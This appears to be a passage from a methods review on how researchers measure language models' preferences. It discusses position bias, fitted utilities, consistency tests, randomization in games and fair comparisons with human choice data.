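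Few language models are this extreme, but many show the same tendency to a lesser degree. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes 27 runs in which language models chose between texts such as film summaries. Depending on the run, the order of the texts decided 8 to 84 percent of the choices, with a median of 40 percent. One model chose the second text about 90 percent of the time, and another chose the first text 92 percent of the time.

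A weaker position effect distorts the pooled answers without making them look like indifference. Suppose a is worth 1 logit more than b, and coming first is worth 3 logits. The model chooses a 98 percent of the time when a comes first (a gap of 4) and 12 percent of the time when b comes first (a gap of −2). The pooled figure is 55 percent, but it would be 73 percent without the position effect.

Pooling can also make a consistent set of values look inconsistent. If b is worth 1 logit more than c, the pooled figure for b over c is also 55 percent. The difference in value between a and c is then 2, and the pooled figure for a over c is 63 percent. The log odds of these three figures are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.54. The first two don't add up to the third, even though the underlying differences in value do. *DIAL* (2026), a study of language models that judge pairs of responses, shows that pooled probabilities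 generally don't fit a single scale of this kind, and estimates the position effect as a separate term instead. If the researcher can read the logits, it is easier to average the two gaps instead of the two probabilities. Here, the average of 4 and −2 is 1, the true difference.

Improving one of the options tests Mazeika and colleagues' view that position habits express indifference. An indifferent model should now take the improved option in either position, while a model that always picks the first option will ignore the change. The open-weight models in the portfolio study passed a similar test, because they never stuck to one label when one portfolio was plainly better. But a model with a position bonus of a few logits would also pass, since a large enough difference in value outweighs the bonus. The improvement has to be small to distinguish indifference from a position bonus.

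### Scores for labels, not for options

A language model choosing between a kayak and another option, labeled "A" and "B", outputs a logit for each label, not a score for the kayak. Both logits depend on the whole prompt. A researcher who writes V(kayak) assumes that one number for the kayak helps explain the gap between the two logits in every prompt that mentions it.

Labels alone can have large effects on a model's choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) varied the letters that stood for two actions in a game. When the models answered immediately, Qwen3.8 27B chose an action 29 percentage points less often if its letter was J than if it was F, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 points more often if its letter was Z than if it was W. When the models reasoned first, the letters made little difference. For example, the models chose J in 47 to 51 percent of replies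 to prompts that offered J and F.

There is also some evidence of values that belong to the options themselves. Mazeika and colleagues gave language models one outcome at a time, without an alternative or an answer label, and recorded the models' internal activity. They then trained a linear formula to predict each outcome's utility from that activity. In larger models, the predicted utilities explained choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices directly. This result is hard to explain if the values exist only in the researcher's description of the labels. It doesn't prove that the models use such values when they choose, because a formula can pick up information that plays no part in the decision.

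### "As if" models of people

Economists use the logit model because people facing two gambles choose roughly as if they looked up a utility for each prize and added Gumbel noise. Economists don't believe people actually do this. If a good fit meant something only when the model matched the real mechanism, most of the work on human choice would be in doubt too.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defends this use of idealized models. It borrows neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries it out. A model of the ideal solution can help explain a system's behavior even if the system only approximates that solution, and departures from the ideal suggest where to look for the real procedure. Ku and colleagues also warn that a failure under one wording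 may reflect the wording rather than a lack of the underlying ability.

Similar behavior in people and language models is weak evidence that a similar process produces it. Both people and GPT-4, asked repeatedly how likely an event is, vary their answers most when the average answer is in the middle of the scale. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because answers that average close to 0 or 100 percent have little room to vary.

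An "as if" model gets its meaning from predicting data that were not used to fit it, but some of these predictions are much easier than others. For one-token answers, the softmax formula already determines how the probabilities change with temperature, so a fit that carries over to a new temperature mostly confirms how the software works. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between the average utilities they fitted at different temperatures, which is about what we would expect from the formula. A better test is to predict answers when the order, wording or type of question changes.

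### Whether fits carry over to new questions

Fitted utilities predict choices on new pairs well when the format stays the same. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven language models predicted an average of 94.4 percent of their choices on other pairs. The options were religions, animals, countries and policies, and the lowest figure for any model on any topic was 88.9 percent. But these preferences did not work as incentives in the behavioral experiments that followed.

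Mazeika and colleagues varied the format more. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. They also changed little when the question came after a long software-engineering task. This is good evidence of a stable ranking, but the correlation would stay the same if every preference became equally stronger or weaker. The researchers had also already removed most of the position effect by pooling answers from both option orders. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

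A fitted model can also predict choices for the wrong reason. In one of Reusens and colleagues' hotel experiments, a language model seemed to treat a high price as a sign of comfort and preferred the more expensive rooms. A logit model can describe such choices, but its weight on price no longer measures how much the guest values money.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether values stay consistent across two ways of asking about them. They gave six language models a one- or two-sentence description of a person's tastes, such as a traveler who mainly wants a low fare. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In others, they gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

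If each item has a single dollar value, the two kinds of answer have to agree. Suppose a language model values one flight at $300 and another at $380, and the listed prices are $200 and $250. The first flight is worth $100 more than it costs and the second $130 more. The second price could therefore rise by $30 before the two flights became equally attractive, and the model should give that answer when asked directly.

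Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times, so that they could separate noise from lasting disagreement. They treat each answer as the sum of what the best-fitting values imply, a persistent discrepancy δ for that question, and noise that is new on every call. With Q questions, r values to estimate, n calls per question and a noise variance of σ², the average squared misfit is expected to be

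(1 − r/Q) σ²/n + (1/Q) Σ δ².

More calls shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged, so with enough calls a researcher can tell a noisy model with stable values from one that has no stable values.

None of the six language models had stable values in this sense. Five failed in all nine combinations of setting and personal description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical misfit was 2 to 6 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two ways of asking differed significantly in 42 to 88 percent of the 48 comparisons, but clearly favored opposite offers in only one to six.

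The rankings therefore carried over much better than the amounts did. Another test also suggests that the amounts were unstable. Ford and colleagues split each of four changes, such as a larger apartment or a shorter flight, into smaller steps. If the values were stable, the answers for the steps would add up to the answer for the whole change. GPT-OSS 120B's answers missed by an average of 8 percent of the price with two steps and 36 percent with 16.

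Each kind of question had only one wording, so the disagreement may come from the wordings as much as from the two ways of asking. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. People would probably fail the test too, since they often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

### A game that calls for randomizing

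Some people vary their answers on purpose, so a language model might also do so for a reason. Foster tested this with a game in which a predictable player loses money. One player, called Row, picks Top or Bottom, while the other, called Column, picks Left or Right. In one version, the prizes were:

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Top | Row $400, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
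| Row picks Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

In equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the other has nothing to exploit. Row has to pick Top half the time, because Left and Right then both pay Column $150 on average. Column has to pick Left a quarter of the time, because Top and Bottom then both pay Row $175 on average. Changing the $400 prize changes Column's strategy but not Row's. Column should pick Left half the time if the prize is $200, and an eighth of the time if it is $800.

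Six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played the game after reasoning. As Row in the $200 version and its equivalents with other stakes, they almost always took the first action listed. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 1,440 of its replies, and the others in at least 96 percent of theirs. Each model picked Top about half the time, which is the equilibrium rate, only because Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts.

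In the $800 version and its equivalents, the models picked Top between 95 and 99.7 percent of the time. People in an earlier experiment picked it 96 percent of the time. Both responded to the size of their own prize, which is the mistake the game was designed to reveal.

When Gemma 4 answered the $400 version without reasoning, it also took the first-listed action every time, so the pooled data would suggest exact indifference between Top and Bottom. But Top pays $250 on average against an opponent who picks at random, while Bottom pays $150, and Gemma 4 nearly always picked Top when it reasoned. In the $800 version, it picked Top 92 percent of the time without reasoning. A bonus for the first position that only the larger prize can outweigh would explain both results better than indifference does.

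As Column, Claude Haiku 5.5 came close to the equilibrium shares without a randomizing tool. It picked Left 19 percent of the time where the equilibrium share was 25 percent, and 17 percent of the time where it was 12.5 percent. Foster read 20 of these replies. In each one, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, though not always correctly, and then argued for a single action. Sometimes it picked Right because Right had the larger share in the mix, and sometimes it picked Left because Left gave the two players more money in total. Its choices varied because its arguments varied, which resembles a random-preference model more than deliberate randomization.

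In a second task, Foster removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability. People given uncertain options tend to spread their choices in proportion to the probabilities, but the language models mostly didn't. Across 9,600 reasoned replies with unequal probabilities, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose the less likely letter. With access to a random number generator, all six models came within 3 percentage points of the stated probabilities on average, about as close as sampling error allows.

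In the game, the models could choose whether to use the generator. Haiku used it almost every time and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used it in only 7 percent of decisions at the two larger prizes and kept picking Top. So a language model can work out that it should randomize and still need an outside device to do it. Raising the temperature can't replace the generator, because it moves choices towards 50 percent regardless of what the strategy requires. When the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.5, the share of Left in Gemma 4's immediate answers as Column at the largest prize rose from 28 to 32 percent, further from the required 12.5 percent.

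The replies were still predictable enough to exploit. Foster used half of each prompt's replies to pick an opponent's best action and the other half to measure that action's earnings. When the models had no generator, the opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than in equilibrium. A table of choice frequencies for each prompt is a good model of the player for the purpose of exploiting it, even though the table contains no preferences.

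### Why a more decisive model can look more coherent

The rate of cycles is a common measure of coherence, but it depends on how large a language model's logit gaps are as well as on how well they fit together. Compare two models with the same ranking of a, b and c, at a temperature of 1:

| | Gaps: a over b, b over c, a over c | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(a,c) | Triples that cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
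| First model | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 62% | 62% | 73% | 21% |
| Second model | 1, 1, 2 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 13% |

In both models, the gaps add up perfectly. The second model has fewer cycles only because its gaps are twice as large. At a temperature of 2, it would cycle 21 percent of the time, like the first. Multiplying the first model's gaps by six would reduce its rate to 0.4 percent without changing its ranking. At a temperature of 0, neither model would produce any cycles.

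This complicates the finding that larger language models have more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models produced fewer cycles but also gave more one-sided answers. Their measure of predictive accuracy has a similar weakness. When two options have close utilities, the majority of a limited number of answers often favors the option with lower utility by chance, so even the correct utilities will seem to predict the wrong choice.

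Reasoning raises the same problem. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that language models obeyed the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity and independence, more often when they reasoned first. They also fitted a logistic curve to choices between sure sums and gambles made by Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model. The curve rose steeply where the gamble's average payoff passed the sure sum. Such decisive choices leave little room for accidental violations of the axioms, so some of the improvement could come from larger gaps in value between the options rather than a better ordering of them.

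Comparing the two directions of a cycle helps to separate these explanations. In the first model, the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" has probability 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.27, and the opposite cycle has probability 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.73. Both are about 10.4 percent. In general, the first probability divided by the second is

exp((gap(a,b) + gap(b,c) − gap(a,c)) / T),

which is 1 whenever the gaps add up. Temperature can make an imbalance larger or smaller, but it can't create one or reverse its direction. A researcher who has removed position effects and still finds more cycles one way than the other has evidence against a single logit scale, and larger gaps would not explain it.

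Decisiveness still has practical value. A person who acts on one sampled answer is better off with the second model, because it picks the better option more often. But they could get the same benefit from the first model by halving its temperature.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

A study that compares people with language models has to ask both groups the same questions, with the options in both orders, because people have position habits too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), position affected people's choices more than the AI agents' choices when the items were in random order. Correcting for position only in the language models would make people look less coherent than they are.

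Each person also has to answer the same question several times. Researchers often sample one language model a hundred times and compare it with a hundred people who each answered once. The human figures then include differences in taste between people, which can produce a majority cycle even if nobody has cyclic preferences. The language model's figures include no such differences unless its prompts vary.

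A comparison of a person and a language model also has to use the same stochastic specification for both. Suppose both choose a safer option 80 percent of the time, and 59 percent of the time when each option's chance of winning is cut to a quarter of its original value. A researcher who fits a logit model to the language model and a tremble model to the person will conclude from the same choice rates that only the person violates expected utility.

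Noise and structure should be measured separately, because noise can hide inconsistency from a statistical test. In the study by Ford and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 27B failed the test of stable values least often, but it had the largest misfit of the six models for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied so much from call to call that the test could rarely rule out chance. Counting failures alone would make it the most consistent model, which it may not be. If people's answers are even noisier, they could pass the test for the same reason. Ford and colleagues recommend asking people the same questions, and such a study should report the amount of noise as well as the number of failures.

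The temperature also belongs in the report, because the level of noise depends on it. Researchers don't always control the temperature. Ford and colleagues left it at the provider's default for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Foster did the same for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Memory is the hardest difference to remove. A language model that starts each question in a new conversation has no access to its earlier answers, but a person may remember theirs and repeat them. This may be why students in the Wharton experiment changed their answers much less often when the repeated question came on the next page.

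Giving the language model a record of its answers doesn't solve this, because the record changes how it chooses. Foster had the six models choose between two letters with equal probability ten times in a row, with their earlier choices listed in the prompt. Five of the six switched letters on 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent choices would produce only about 12 such sequences. The formula that converts switching rates into error rates has no solution for such data, because independent errors can't produce a switching rate above 50 percent.

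Researchers can make repeated answers more independent by spacing out the repeats for people, mixing in other questions, and starting a new conversation for each of the language model's answers. People's tastes may then drift between repeats, while the language model's logits stay the same as long as the prompt and the model do. Comparing people's early repeats with their late ones would show how much of their switching comes from drift.
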